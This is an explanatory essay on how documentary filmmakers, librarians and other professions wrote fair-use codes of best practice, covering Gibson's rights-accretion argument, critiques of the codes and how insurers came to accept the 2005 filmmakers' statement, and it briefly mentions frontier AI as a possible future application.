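# Best-practice codes written by practitioners: fair use in copyright and the case for frontier AI

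## Why unclear law makes people give up lawful uses

A code of best practices in fair use is a profession's statement of when its members consider it lawful to use copyrighted material without permission. American documentary filmmakers published one in November 2005, and librarians, teachers and museums later wrote their own. Insurers who had turned away films with unlicensed clips changed their policy, and broadcasters and universities changed their practice too, even though Congress had not changed the copyright statute. People who test or deploy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) also work under law that leaves the legality of much of what they do unclear, and practitioners' codes might resolve some of that uncertainty. To judge whether they could, we need to know how unclear law affected filmmakers before they wrote their code.

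Such codes are a form of soft law, meaning norms that are not legally binding but influence conduct and sometimes legal decisions. Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and best practices in soft law, none of which a government can directly enforce. Hard law means statutes and regulations, which require ample time and bureaucratic procedure, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

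Hard law can take the form of rules or standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. A driver can easily check it against the speedometer, but it catches some harmless drivers and misses some dangerous ones. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Whether 60 was reasonable depends on the rain and the traffic, so the driver has to guess what a court would later decide if anyone complained. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, attributes the difference to timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards.

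Fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, is a standard. Judges devised it in the nineteenth century and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1976. Section 107 of the Copyright Act, which Rothman (2014), in *Copyright's Private Ordering and the "Next Great Copyright Act"*, quotes at length, directs courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
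2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

A use is transformative when its purpose or character differs from the original's, as when a film about bias in television news shows newscasts to criticise them. Being transformative counts in the user's favour under the first factor, but does not decide the case alone.

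No formula combines the four fair-use factors. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, cites the leading copyright treatise's observation that in the three major fair-use cases the Supreme Court had decided by then, each higher court had overturned the one below it. A filmmaker's lawyer could read every precedent and still not know whether a particular use was fair.

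Guessing wrong about fair use can be expensive. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024), a court can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner can choose these instead of actual damages, so using a clip can lead to a large award even if the owner lost no money. Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier on statutory damages and find that the law gives little guidance on where in the range an award should fall. Even a good defence costs money. Rothman cites a 2013 survey in which the median cost of copyright litigation that went beyond discovery ranged from $300,000 to about $1.6 million, depending on how much was at stake. An injunction can also stop a film's release after the investors have spent their money.

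### What filmmakers cut and what they paid for

For *Untold Stories* (2004), Patricia Aufderheide, who taught communication at American University, and Peter Jaszi, who taught law there, studied how 45 documentary filmmakers dealt with rights problems. The researchers found filmmakers through business networks and festival catalogues and picked those who made the creative decisions, mostly directors. Students and faculty at the university used a questionnaire to interview them about rights problems in finished films, projects that had stalled over rights, and their experience with other people's use of their own footage. The filmmakers then reviewed the written summaries. The sample wasn't random, and Aufderheide and Jaszi wanted to find a solution as well as describe the problem, so the interviews are better evidence of how filmmakers made these decisions than of how often they made a particular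 choice.

The documentary filmmaker Jon Else filmed stagehands watching *The Simpsons* on a backstage television during Wagner's *Ring* cycle. Fair use might have covered the shot, but Else had been through enough depositions that he didn't think it was worth a court case, so he replaced the picture on the television with his own footage. Linda Goode Bryant cut a scene in which a main character sings along with the radio while painting her porch, although a lawyer at a producers' workshop had said such a scene shouldn't be a problem. Jan Krawitz stopped filming in a school gym because the teacher was playing "YMCA", and had the class start again without it. Several filmmakers now had music turned off before they began shooting, which changed the scenes they were there to document.

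Others paid for permission. Jack Walsh wanted about 15 seconds of *Dead Man Walking* for a programme on the opera of the same name. The studio asked for roughly $6,000 and told him to also get the consent of the actors, extras and musicians. Clearing the clip took two people weeks of work and cost about $8,500, for broadcast rights only. The makers of *Deadline*, a film against the death penalty, owed more than $50,000 for under 12 minutes of archive news footage. Using some of that footage might have been fair use, but they could not afford the research to find out.

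These choices grew out of what Aufderheide and Jaszi named the clearance culture, in which everyone in the business expected a filmmaker to get permission for every borrowed item, whether or not the law required it. Much of the pressure came from gatekeepers, the bodies whose consent a filmmaker needs in practice. Broadcasters required errors and omissions insurance, which covers legal claims over a film's content, and insurers wanted a detailed record of clearances before writing a policy. Else called the insurance the "chokepoint". Robert Stone believed that a filmmaker who ever made a claim on such a policy would never get another. Jeffrey Tuchman was willing to gamble but said, "I don't have the option to say, 'I'll take the risk'".

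Filmmakers also helped sustain the clearance culture. They thought of copyright as a nearly absolute right, trained interns to clear rights, and warned their students against relying on fair use. Most also admitted that they occasionally relied on it themselves, but they did so off the record because they feared being sued or becoming pariahs in the trade.

Not every licence in the study meant that a filmmaker had given up a lawful use. Some fees bought access to footage that only an archive held, and some of the music would have been hard to defend as fair use. *Fair Use*, a later summary for filmmakers by Aufderheide and Jaszi, claimed only that "some" of the money and time was unnecessary. In Current's *Doc-makers get specific about copyright fair use* (2005), Jaszi said that suits over fair use were rare and that producers nearly always won them. A lawyer for the filmmakers could name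 only one recent defeat, which involved long clips of Elvis Presley performances.

### How needless licences shrink fair use

James Gibson, a law professor, argued in the 2007 article that cautious people change the law without any action by Congress or the courts. If he is right, one filmmaker's caution affects other people too. His argument depends on the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market, which courts and commentators have often treated as the most important of the four.

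That factor is circular. An owner loses licence fees through an unlicensed use only if the owner had a right to charge for it, which is what the court has to decide. Judges try to avoid this by counting only markets that exist or that owners are likely to develop. This is sensible enough, but it makes the law depend on what users have been paying for.

In Gibson's example, a user in Year One wants a small, transformative excerpt for which nobody sells licences, and has perhaps an 80% chance of winning on fair use. The 20% risk of losing frightens the user into buying a licence anyway. Others do the same, and by Year Three there is an active market in licences for that kind of excerpt. In Year Four someone goes to court without a licence, and the owner can show a real stream of fees that such uses would cut off. The user's chance of winning is now 20%. Neighbouring uses that once looked perfectly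 safe then become doubtful, people start buying licences for those too, and the cycle repeats.

The percentages are illustrations, but at least one case followed the pattern closely. Publishers persuaded most copy shops to pay fees for the packets of readings that university students buy, then sued a shop that refused. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the federal appeals court ruled against the shop, partly because its competitors were paying. A dissenting judge objected that collecting the fees could not give the publishers a right to them.

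People who rely on fair use keep quiet about it, as the filmmakers did, while owners advertise every licence they sell, so unlicensed uses do little to slow the process. Gibson compared the users to players in a prisoner's dilemma: they would all gain if they all refused to pay for a given use, but anyone who refuses alone has a weaker case in court.

Courts have limited this somewhat. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the federal appeals court in New York held that an owner cannot close off transformative uses merely by selling licences for them. But the ruling protects a clip only once a judge has agreed that its use is transformative, which the parties often dispute.

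A broader objection is that fair use is more predictable than Gibson supposed, since several scholars have sorted the decided cases into types and found patterns. Gibson (2020) replies in *Rights Accretion Redux* with figures from one such study, by Matthew Sag. Even a transformative use that copies just part of a work, with an individual as defendant, wins only about 87% of the time, and published cases are a skewed sample. More tellingly, Gibson admits that in his own consulting he still advised clients to buy the licence when he was fairly sure he could win their cases.

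In the same essay Gibson withdrew two parts of the original argument. He had relied too much on users' dislike of risk, since legal fees and the threat of an injunction can pressure even someone indifferent to risk to get a licence. He had also thought it practically impossible for users to act together and persuade their insurers to go along, which the documentary filmmakers later did.

### Why the cheaper choice was not available

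Do legal costs alone explain the licences? An invented example helps to separate them from the demands of gatekeepers. Suppose a filmmaker can license a clip for $8,000 or rely on fair use. The chance that the owner sues is 1%. A defence costs $300,000, and after paying for it the filmmaker still has a 20% chance of losing $150,000, the top award for one work. The expected cost of relying on fair use is

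1% × ($300,000 + 20% × $150,000) = 1% × $330,000 = $3,300.

That is less than half the price of the licence, so a filmmaker who could bear the small risk of ruin, or spread it over many films, ought to use the clip without paying. The licence becomes cheaper once the chance of a suit passes about 2.4%, or even at 1% if a defence costs as much as the top of Rothman's range. But if suits over short clips are as rare as Jaszi said, relying on fair use is cheaper on average.

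The filmmaker still buys the licence, because without it the insurer will not issue a policy, and no broadcaster will show an uninsured film. One director in *Untold Stories* received $20,000 from public television for a documentary. Without the licence, a filmmaker is certain to lose a sum of that size, so a 1% chance of a lawsuit hardly affects the decision. In WIPO's international guide *Rights Clearance*, the producer's main risk is likewise that the finished work never reaches an audience.

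The insurer's caution is also reasonable. In 2007 Gibson put the premium for an independent film with no obvious legal problems at under $10,000. At the odds in the example, one uncleared clip would use up at least a third of that, and the insurer gains nothing if the clip improves the scene. Gibson also found that the application form insurers used had instructions to consider the likelihood of any claim, whatever its merits. Under that test a strong fair-use argument helps very little, because owners can sue over lawful uses too.

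In the example, if Congress abolished the $150,000 award, the expected cost would fall only from $3,300 to $3,000, and the filmmaker would still buy the licence because the insurer would still ask for it. Changing what the insurer accepts has a much larger effect, and *Untold Stories* describes a small case of this. Jack Walsh wanted about ten seconds of an old CBS film for a documentary on the gay-rights activist Harry Hay, and CBS refused to license them. A lawyer wrote a six-page opinion letter formally concluding that the use was lawful, and the insurance company approved the clip, although the statute, the damages and CBS's power to sue had not changed.

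## How the fair-use codes were written and what they say

Jack Walsh's lawyer had persuaded an insurer to accept one clip, but Aufderheide and Jaszi wanted a document that all filmmakers could use with their insurers. *Untold Stories* had recommended several remedies, including a nonprofit clearinghouse for rights and new legislation on orphan works, whose owners can't be found. Those remedies required help from copyright owners or votes in Congress, but filmmakers could write a statement of best practices in fair use without either.

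The codes had a small precedent in film studies. Publishers of academic books on film used to refuse frame enlargements, stills taken from the film itself, unless the author had cleared the rights. In 1993 a task force of the Society for Cinema Studies reported in the society's journal that printing such stills was a core fair use. The society sent copies of the report to publishers and gave more to scholars to pass on, and the publishers changed their practice, according to notes on a talk by Jaszi that Tushnet (2015) published. Jaszi's explanation was that scholars obviously ought to be able to print relevant illustrations, and the publishers needed only a little encouragement.

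The theory behind the codes came from Michael Madison, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, who surveyed more than a century of fair-use decisions in a 2004 article. According to Aufderheide, Butler and Jaszi's summary, judges repeatedly asked about the mission and values of the user's community and were more likely to approve a use that served a socially valuable mission. If so, a profession could improve its members' chances in court by writing down how they used other people's work and why.

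### From interviews to a signed statement

Aufderheide's centre at American University, now the Center for Media and Social Impact (2016), later published its method for other professions to follow. Coordinators first find out why people are not using fair use and in which situations they most often get stuck. Members of the profession then meet to discuss what is fair in those situations and what the limits are. The remaining steps are drafting, legal review, endorsements and teaching.

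Aufderheide and Jaszi coordinated the filmmakers' code. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for the 2004 study, funded the drafting together with the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation. According to Project DISCO, Aufderheide brought the idea to the director Gordon Quinn at a festival in Amsterdam in 2004, arguing that documentary makers could set the industry's expectations themselves, and Quinn agreed to take part.

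The 45 interviews for *Untold Stories* served as the study. Research libraries followed the same pattern for their 2012 code. According to the Association of Research Libraries' *Code of Best Practices in Fair Use for Academic and Research Libraries*, researchers held long interviews with 65 librarians, at institutions from Ivy League colleges to rural satellite campuses. Many librarians were deciding copyright questions for their whole institution without knowing what their peers would accept, and they often gave up uses they could have defended. The association, which has 126 member libraries, coordinated the code with two centres at American University, and the Mellon Foundation paid for it. The Center for Media and Social Impact's *A Decade of Fair Use Education Pays Off* lists the foundation among the main funders of the codes.

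Five filmmakers' organisations hosted the discussions that led to the 2005 statement. The discussions took place over about a year in different parts of the country, according to *A Fair Shake for Fair Use*, which White wrote for the International Documentary Association, one of the five hosts. Aufderheide (2007), in *How Documentary Filmmakers Overcame their Fear of Quoting*, calls them "quiet meetings" of experienced members but does not say how many were held. Participants first asked themselves which uses they considered fair in their own work, whether or not a broadcaster or insurer would allow them. They then asked whether they would still consider those uses fair if someone else did the same with their films.

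The librarians discussed short hypothetical cases in small groups, in five cities, between October 2010 and August 2011. Their code does not give the number of sessions. The Center for Social Media's *Code of Best Practices in Fair Use for Media Literacy Education*, written by teachers in 2008, records ten meetings with more than 150 educators.

Many filmmakers doubted that the discussions would change anything and asked whether a test case would be better. Jaszi answered that there was very little litigation to build on and that no single case would settle the matter for everyone. He had found nine fair-use cases about documentaries since 1996, and the filmmakers had won six of them. Filmmakers also pointed out that insurers and broadcasters controlled the process. Aufderheide and Jaszi replied that these gatekeepers would not give up practices that protected them unless somebody gave them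 a new tool.

It is not entirely clear how much of the text came from the practitioners, despite the word "filmmakers'" in the title. Before the drafting meetings, Aufderheide and Jaszi had published a list of four situations the statement would cover, and the final version covers the same four. They had also named considerations that might matter, such as the amount of material, its prominence in the film and the terms of any available licence. For the libraries' code, the Association of Research Libraries writes that "the research team developed a consensus approach" from the group discussions. So the professors supplied the structure and much of the legal reasoning, while the practitioners decided which uses they were willing to defend and within what limits. The librarians left out issues they could not agree on.

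Five lawyers, three in private practice and two law professors, then reviewed the filmmakers' draft to make sure it did not recommend anything that would get people into trouble. Aufderheide, Butler and Jaszi describe the codes' reviewers as independent, but they were only partly so. Michael Donaldson had been president and general counsel of the International Documentary Association, and Madison, whose article gave the project its theory, sat on the boards for both the filmmakers and the librarians. The librarians added that their reviewers were not giving legal advice.

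The Association of Independent Video and Filmmakers and its four partners issued the *Documentary Filmmakers' Statement of Best Practices in Fair Use* on 18 November 2005, after their boards had approved the text. Thirteen other bodies endorsed it, including the Independent Television Service and the series *P.O.V.*, which both brought documentaries to public television. Five associations of librarians and art scholars endorsed the library code.

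The University Film and Video Association, which represented more than 100 film schools, immediately began helping its members teach the statement, using a DVD from Aufderheide's centre. It also offered $1,000 prizes for short films that applied the statement. The drafters had kept examples out of the statement because examples would become dated and readers might treat them as the only permitted uses. Instead, they put film clips on a website, including some from filmmakers who now publicly admitted that they had relied on fair use for years.

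### Why copyright owners had no seat

No studio, record company or commercial archive co-wrote the 2005 statement. The librarians stated outright in their code that it "was not negotiated with rights holders" and was not a compromise with other people's interests.

One reason was bad experience with earlier guidelines on educational copying, which universities and publishers had negotiated. The Association of Research Libraries considered nearly all such guidelines too restrictive. Aufderheide made a related argument that when copyright law spells out each permitted use in detail, every clause becomes a fight between large corporate owners and individual users, who also have to represent people who will later need to borrow for purposes nobody has thought of.

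The other reason was legal. The Center for Media and Social Impact argues that almost 175 years of decisions show that courts give weight to a profession's own consensus about what is fair. A text negotiated with record companies would give a judge poor evidence of what conscientious documentary makers think is fair.

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor, objects that this makes the codes one-sided. People who want to use others' work without paying wrote down when they may do so, and nobody who stands to lose the fees took part. A judge who treated a code as a neutral account of fairness would be relying on only one party's view.

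Aufderheide and Jaszi answer that documentary makers both use other people's material and license their own footage to others. Aufderheide made the same point in the Los Angeles Times' *Copyright isn't the last word*. The statement opens with a warning that filmmakers do not tolerate abuse of fair use, which could hurt their own businesses. Because filmmakers are both users and owners, the meetings included the question about other people using one's own films.

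This is a good answer where filmmakers borrow from each other, but a weaker one for music and Hollywood films. A documentary director may well own interviews that another director wants to quote, but is unlikely to own a hit song or live on the fees advertisers and film studios pay for one. Asking "would I mind if someone did this to me?" protects owners only to the extent that the person asking has something similar to lose. Librarians and schoolteachers own even less of what they want to use, so the answer hardly works for their codes.

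A code also takes nothing directly from copyright owners, who can still sue, and courts can ignore it. But this defence weakens as a code becomes more effective, because once insurers and broadcasters act on it, owners lose some licence fees without having had a say. Madison (2010), in *Some Optimism About Fair Use and Copyright Law*, accepts that no private group has the authority to decide in advance what fair use is, and calls that criticism "irrefutable" at its core. He defends the codes on practical grounds, because new court decisions come slowly and the codes had got films released that rights clearance would otherwise have stopped. He suspected that the codes did no harm to other creators, but acknowledged that there was no data.

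The text of the filmmakers' code is the best check on the charge that it is one-sided. If the filmmakers had simply written down what they wanted, they would have accepted few limits.

### A principle and its limitations

Each of the four parts of the 2005 statement describes a situation, states a principle about fair use, and then lists limitations. Some principles are firmer than others. Filmmakers consider critical uses "generally permissible" and think illustrative quotation should generally count as fair. Incidentally captured material is acceptable to a reasonable extent, and historical material only "in some instances".

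The statement sets no numerical limits, such as 30 seconds or 10% of a song. The librarians defended the same choice in their own code, since fair use depends on how and why somebody uses the material. In terms of the earlier comparison with speed limits, the statement is still a standard, though a narrower one than the statute. A director has to ask whether a quotation is longer than it needs to be, or whether anyone on the crew told the subject to turn on the radio, instead of weighing four abstract factors. Directors can usually answer these questions because they are about filmmaking.

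The statement rests on two questions that, in the drafters' reading of the cases, judges keep coming back to: whether the user transformed the material by giving it a different purpose, and whether the amount used was appropriate to that purpose. The drafters thought judges also cared whether the user had acted reasonably and in good faith by the standards of the field, and they offered the statement as evidence of those standards.

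Aufderheide and colleagues describe the limitations as the outer bounds of what the community agreed on, and the statement says that its four situations do not exhaust fair use. A use that breaks a limitation may therefore still be lawful. An insurer working from a checklist may not accept this, and Madison lists among the drawbacks of codes the risk that people will read the best practices as the most they are allowed to do.

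### One clip under four headings

Suppose a director is making a documentary about nurses and wants to use 20 seconds of an invented 1970s hospital drama, *Ward Nine*. In the scene, a nurse silently takes the blame for a surgeon's mistake while the theme music plays. What the statement allows depends on how the director uses the clip.

**Critique.** The narrator points out that the surgeon gets all the close-ups and the nurse has no lines. The director may use as much of the scene as viewers need to grasp the criticism, so 20 seconds is fine and two minutes might be. It doesn't matter if the ridicule reduces the studio's sales, just as a newspaper may quote from a book in a damning review. The limit comes when the clips no longer serve the criticism and start to satisfy the audience's taste for the drama itself. Three whole episodes with an occasional remark would be a substitute for buying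 the series. Passport Video, the defendant in the Elvis Presley case, exceeded this limit. Its 16-hour biography gave viewers long performances to enjoy, and the company advertised them.

**Illustration.** Now the film argues that Americans in the 1970s expected nurses to defer to doctors, and shows a clip from *Ward Nine* as an example. The director is using the drama to make a point about American attitudes rather than to comment on the drama itself. This is still generally fair, but the director should credit the clip, draw on a range of sources where possible, and keep each quotation no longer than necessary. Eight seconds might be enough, alongside clips from two or three other series. The director also may not use the clip merely to save the cost of shooting equivalent footage, such as a shot of a hospital corridor.

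**Incidental capture.** A crew films a retired nurse at home while a rerun of *Ward Nine* plays on her television. Under the statement, fair use should protect filmmakers from having to falsify reality, so the director may leave the television on, provided that nobody on the crew asked for the programme and that it is integral to the scene without being its main interest. The director should credit the programme, and its theme music must not continue after the film cuts to another scene. Jon Else's shot of stagehands watching *The Simpsons* would probably have qualified, since they had the programme on anyway, as would the gym class exercising to "YMCA" that Jan Krawitz stopped and restarted.

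**Historical sequence.** Suppose nurses picketed the studio after the episode aired, and the film tells the story of the protest. The clip shows viewers what the nurses were angry about. This category has the strictest conditions. The director should be able to show that:

- the film was not designed around the clip;
- the clip serves a critical illustrative function, and there is no suitable substitute;
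- nobody will license it, or only on terms that are excessive for a reasonable budget;
- the film uses no more of it than the point requires;
- the film does not lean too heavily on one source for its clips;
- the film identifies the copyright owner.

Under the condition about licences, the outcome depends on what the studio offers. If it offers the clip for $500 and the film has a budget of $150,000, the director should pay. If it refuses, or asks for $20,000, the director can claim fair use. For a price in between, somebody has to decide what "excessive" means. Of the four categories, only this one makes fair use depend on whether a licence is available, which brings back the circularity that worried Gibson. If studios start selling historical clips at moderate prices, filmmakers have less fair use under their own statement. The condition is hard to explain as wishful thinking by people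 who don't want to pay. Documentary makers earn money from historical footage themselves, and the drafters wrote that without limits the principle could defeat the legitimate interests of owners, including filmmakers.

The same 20 seconds can therefore be free in one film and cost money in another. A director who adds two sentences about how the scene portrays nurses can move the clip from history to critique, where there is no need to check what a license would cost. This is partly how the law is supposed to work, because using a clip for a different purpose is a different use. But it also gives directors a reason to add commentary to satisfy their lawyers. Roger Memos, who relied on fair use for clips in the documentary *Sweet Adversity*, said in the Center for Media and Social Impact's *Roger C. Memos* that "you definitely had to tweak the story and the editing" to make some of them work.

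### Limits that are stricter than the law

Rothman also objects that some of the limitations demand more than copyright law does. This is almost the opposite of the complaint about one-sidedness, but both can be right, because a group that leaves out its opponents may still accept limits that those opponents could not have won in court, particularly if it wants to look responsible to insurers.

One target is the rule about captured music. Under the 2005 statement, music that a crew happens to record should not serve as a synch track, meaning a song that a producer would normally license to accompany the pictures. The statement's example of what to avoid is cutting the sequence to the music's beat. The concern is valid because film producers pay songwriters to use their songs with pictures. A director who edits a scene around a song to exploit it is therefore taking something from a real market,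 and courts consider that harm under the fourth fair-use factor.

Cutting on the beat is a poor sign that music is substituting for a synch track, however. In *Mad Hot Ballroom*, Amy Sewell's film about children learning to dance, an editor could hardly avoid cutting on the beat, because the children move on it. The statement warns only that such editing *might* make the music a substitute, so a careful reader would not treat it as a ban. Rothman's worry is more realistic about careless readers, because people tend to enforce what they can check, and cuts on the beat are easier to check in an editing room than the purpose behind the warning. The Center for Social Media's *Code of Best Practices in Fair Use for Online Video* (2008) dropped the reference to the beat. Its criteria are whether the material was requested, whether it belongs to the scene, and whether it has become the main focus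 of interest.

Rothman's second example comes from OpenCourseWare, the free online publication of university course materials that MIT made famous. Lecture slides are full of other people's charts, photographs and film stills, and a university that puts them on the open web can no longer rely on the exceptions that apply in a classroom. The people who prepare these courses wrote a code in 2009. It helped MIT publish 31 new courses within a year that it had previously ruled out because of the copyrighted material in them, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *Success of Fair Use Codes of Best Practices* (2012). But Rothman criticises the code for limiting teachers to one example for each point.

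This objection is the strongest of the three. Courts consider how much of a given work the user took, and showing a second painter's work doesn't take more of the first one's. Many points also need two examples. An art historian explaining how brushwork changed between 1860 and 1890 has to show a painting from each end of the period. The filmmakers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about illustration, since they ask directors to draw on a *range* of sources and allow any number of short quotations that build up a pattern. Both groups were interpreting the same statute, so at least one of the limits must come from the profession's habits or nervousness.

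Attribution is the third example. Section 107 does not mention giving credit, and a filmmaker who names the studio can still infringe its copyright. Yet the filmmakers ask for credit in all of their four categories except critique. The reason is good faith, and the online video code treats credit as one way of showing it. Crediting a film clip takes only a line at the end of the film. Crediting a song is harder when it comes from a car passing during an interview and nobody on the crew recognises it. If the use is otherwise fair, failing to identify the song should not make it unlawful.

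A profession can reasonably expect its members to give credit. But the statement lists credit alongside conditions that courts do consider, such as the length of a quotation, and a filmmaker or an insurer cannot tell from the text which conditions are legal limits and which are professional courtesy. A sentence making that distinction would have answered most of this objection.

### Did the codes record a practice or propose one?

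By its own account, the 2005 statement describes both what many documentary makers were already doing and what others would consider proper if nobody stood in their way. Most of the filmmakers interviewed for *Untold Stories* sometimes relied on fair use in private, which supports the first part of that account. But documentary makers' normal practice was still to clear the rights to everything they used. To set that habit aside, participants in the meetings were told to ignore what broadcasters and insurers would accept.

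The library code was closer to a proposal. Librarians told the interviewers that they did not know what their colleagues considered acceptable, so there was little shared practice to write down. In the discussions, they rejected the numerical limits on classroom copying that educators and publishers had agreed on in 1976. Aufderheide, Butler and Jaszi say that a code should look for the best way to handle a recurring problem, rather than preserve whatever the most cautious practitioners do.

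By 2008 people were posting video remixes and parodies online in huge numbers, but they had no professional association to speak for them. Aufderheide and Jaszi chaired a committee of scholars and lawyers that studied the videos and wrote the code for online video. It has the same form as the other codes, with six situations instead of four, but it is not really a practitioner-written code.

Madison thinks critics who treat the codes as an appeal to custom misunderstand them, because the practitioners who wrote them were saying both "this is what we do" and "this is what we believe we should do". That is a fair description, but it means the codes are partly proposals. Courts give weight to long practice partly because people followed it before they had a lawsuit in mind, and that reason doesn't apply to a proposal. Rothman, who has set out six tests for deciding when a custom deserves that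 weight, can reasonably ask which sentences of a code describe custom and which express hopes.

Whether a use needs a licence can change over time. Gibson described how licences that nobody needed turned into a market that courts then protected. A published code may start the reverse process, in which filmmakers use clips openly, others follow their example, and a 2005 proposal becomes ordinary practice. The rule was once that a film could not open with a montage of clips unless on-screen text commented on them. According to the Center for Media and Social Impact, filmmakers have since reversed that rule, and montages now routinely rely on fair use.

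### The main codes since 2005

By January 2012, eight groups besides the research libraries had written codes. Georgia State University Library's *Codes of Best Practice for Fair Use* (2015) also lists journalists, and codes for software and open textbooks came later.

- **November 2005:** documentary filmmakers
- **June 2008:** online video, written by a committee of experts
- **November 2008:** media literacy teachers
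- **2009:** OpenCourseWare
- **2009:** dance archivists, sponsored by the Dance Heritage Coalition
- **2010:** communication scholars
- **2010:** poetry, released by the Poetry Foundation
- **January 2012:** academic and research libraries
- **2013:** journalists
- **2014:** libraries and archives with orphan works in their collections
- **2015:** the visual arts, published by the College Art Association
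- **2018:** software preservation
- **2021:** open educational resources, such as free textbooks

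## How insurers and broadcasters came to accept the filmmakers' statement

When five filmmakers' groups released their statement in November 2005, insurers were refusing to cover fair use. The insurance broker Debra Kozee said in the Center for Media and Social Impact's *Insurer accepts Fair Use claims!* that policies had excluded unlicensed material "except in extremely rare circumstances for a much higher than standard premium". By May 2007, the four insurers that documentary makers used most had announced they would cover fair use. Most accounts of those eighteen months come from people who took part, above all Aufderheide. These accounts agree on the order of events, though each organisation tends to emphasise its own role.

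### Three films that nobody could license

The first filmmakers to rely on the statement had films due at the Sundance festival in January 2006. *How American Filmmakers Created a Code of Best Practices in Fair Use* (Aufderheide, 2024) describes three of these films. Kirby Dick's *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* attacked Hollywood's ratings system and used more than a hundred film clips. Dick could not license them because the studios' licences forbade using a clip to criticise the film or the industry. Ricki Stern and Annie Sundberg had built *The Trials of Darryl Hunt*, about a man falsely charged with murder, on two decades of local television footage. The station then refused to license any of it, apparently because it was considering a film of its own. Byron Hurt's *Hip-Hop: Beyond Beats and Rhymes* criticised misogyny in rap and quoted a great deal of it. Hurt never considered asking the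 rappers for permission.

Nobody could accuse these directors of trying to save on fees, so their films made good first cases. Television programmers picked up all three films before they had errors and omissions insurance, which usually comes first. The Independent Television Service (ITVS) had a particular reason to be flexible, because it had co-produced Hurt's film and would otherwise have had to shelve it.

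The cable channel IFC became involved through a meeting that Aufderheide and Jaszi held with broadcast executives in December 2005. IFC then asked Michael Donaldson, one of the lawyers who had reviewed the statement, to help it write an internal policy on fair use. Under that policy it co-produced and showed Dick's film. It also used the policy to negotiate with studios over *Wanderlust*, a film about road movies that was running far over budget because of its clips. The studios lowered their prices after IFC reminded them that it could use the material without a licence if it had to. IFC still paid for licences, but its fair use claim saved it $400,000, according to *Fair Use Put to Good Use*, an article that Aufderheide wrote for the International Documentary Association in 2007.

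Public broadcasters began to accept the statement at about the same time. PBS and ITVS accepted a late cut of Hurt's film in principle, relying on the statement and a lawyer's letter confirming that Hurt had followed it. In April 2006 the general counsel of PBS sent the statement to every general manager and general counsel in the network, as Aufderheide reported the following year. The Boston station WGBH gave its producers the statement. HBO, which took *The Trials of Darryl Hunt*, and two other cable channels relied on the statement case by case.

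### From one insured film to four insurers

Errors and omissions policies were all much alike, and some insurance brokers saw that covering fair use would give them something different to sell. In autumn 2006 Jaszi, Kozee and Simon Kilmurry, who ran the series *P.O.V.*, organised meetings to explain the statement to insurers. Kozee then took Hurt's film to several companies. The film was a demanding test because it quoted unlicensed hip-hop videos and music throughout.

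Several insurers were interested, and all of them wanted a legal opinion letter. Jaszi, one of the two people who had coordinated the statement, wrote the letter, and AIG issued the first policy to insure a film under the statement. Kozee thought AIG was first partly because its offices were around the corner from hers in New York and she kept running into its representative.

AIG then quietly offered the same cover to other documentary makers. Media/Professional Insurance (MediaPro) was the first insurer to announce its terms, at the International Documentary Association's party for Oscar nominees in Beverly Hills on 22 February 2007. Donaldson, who had suggested the scheme to MediaPro, says the audience gave the news a standing ovation. Chubb followed, and then OneBeacon in April. Aufderheide recalls that once one insurer had advertised the cover, the others began advertising it too.

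For Chubb, at least, the change was smaller than the announcement suggests. Its media liability manager, Ken Goldstein, said the company had already been willing in principle to consider fair-use claims. The statement persuaded it to put that willingness in writing as a standard endorsement, a clause that an insurer adds to a policy to extend or limit what it covers. This still mattered a good deal to filmmakers, because a director can plan a film around a clause that any broker can ask for, without depending on an underwriter to make an exception.

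### Who pays if the owner sues

Suppose the director of the nurses documentary wants to keep the clip from *Ward Nine* without a licence. The director first uses the statement to decide whether using the clip is fair use and how long it can be, then prepares a shot list or clip log that records the source of every clip and the reason for using it. A lawyer watches the finished film, sometimes asks for cuts, and signs an opinion letter. The insurer relies on the letter to add the fair-use endorsement, and the broadcaster relies on the policy. According to *Documentary Basics for Filmmakers*, a guide by the law firm FWRV, distributors generally demand that the policy name them as additional insureds so that it covers them too.

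The statement helped mainly with lawyers' opinion letters. Such letters had worked before 2005, as they did for Jack Walsh. In 2000 the filmmaker Jed Riffe got a policy and a national PBS broadcast for a film with unlicensed footage from *60 Minutes*, after a lawyer wrote that Riffe had used only as much as his point needed. But the Center for Media and Social Impact calls Riffe lucky, because few lawyers knew fair use well and his also worked for George Lucas. The statement let a lawyer compare a clip with a page of conditions about filmmaking, instead of reasoning from a few court cases about other subjects.

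AIG asked for a letter from an experienced copyright lawyer confirming that the use was fair use. Chubb instead wanted a lawyer's letter verifying that the use fell within the statement's principles, according to the Center for Media and Social Impact's *Another Insurer for Fair Use*. Chubb might therefore not insure a lawful use that breaks one of the statement's limitations.

Under MediaPro's scheme, the Fair Use Project, which Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society had set up in 2006, also promised to defend some filmmakers for free if they followed the statement. The centre's founder, Lawrence Lessig, had once dismissed fair use as merely the right to hire a lawyer. *Fair Use Project Helps Launch Breakthrough Initiative For Documentary Filmmakers* (Gelman, 2007) announced that the free defence was for "certain filmmakers" only, that Donaldson and other lawyers would defend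 the rest at reduced rates, and that MediaPro would cover the liability if the defence failed.

MediaPro's president expected to charge $200 to $2,000 on top of the normal premium. The company accepted letters from six named lawyers, including Donaldson and Anthony Falzone, the head of the Fair Use Project. It also required a complete shot list.

Arithmetic shows why the free defence was valuable to an insurer. At the invented odds used earlier for the $8,000 clip, an insurer that pays for everything can expect to lose $3,300, more than MediaPro's highest surcharge. If someone else defends the case for free, the insurer pays only the $150,000 award, and only when the owner sues and the defence fails, so its expected loss is

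1% × 20% × $150,000 = $300.

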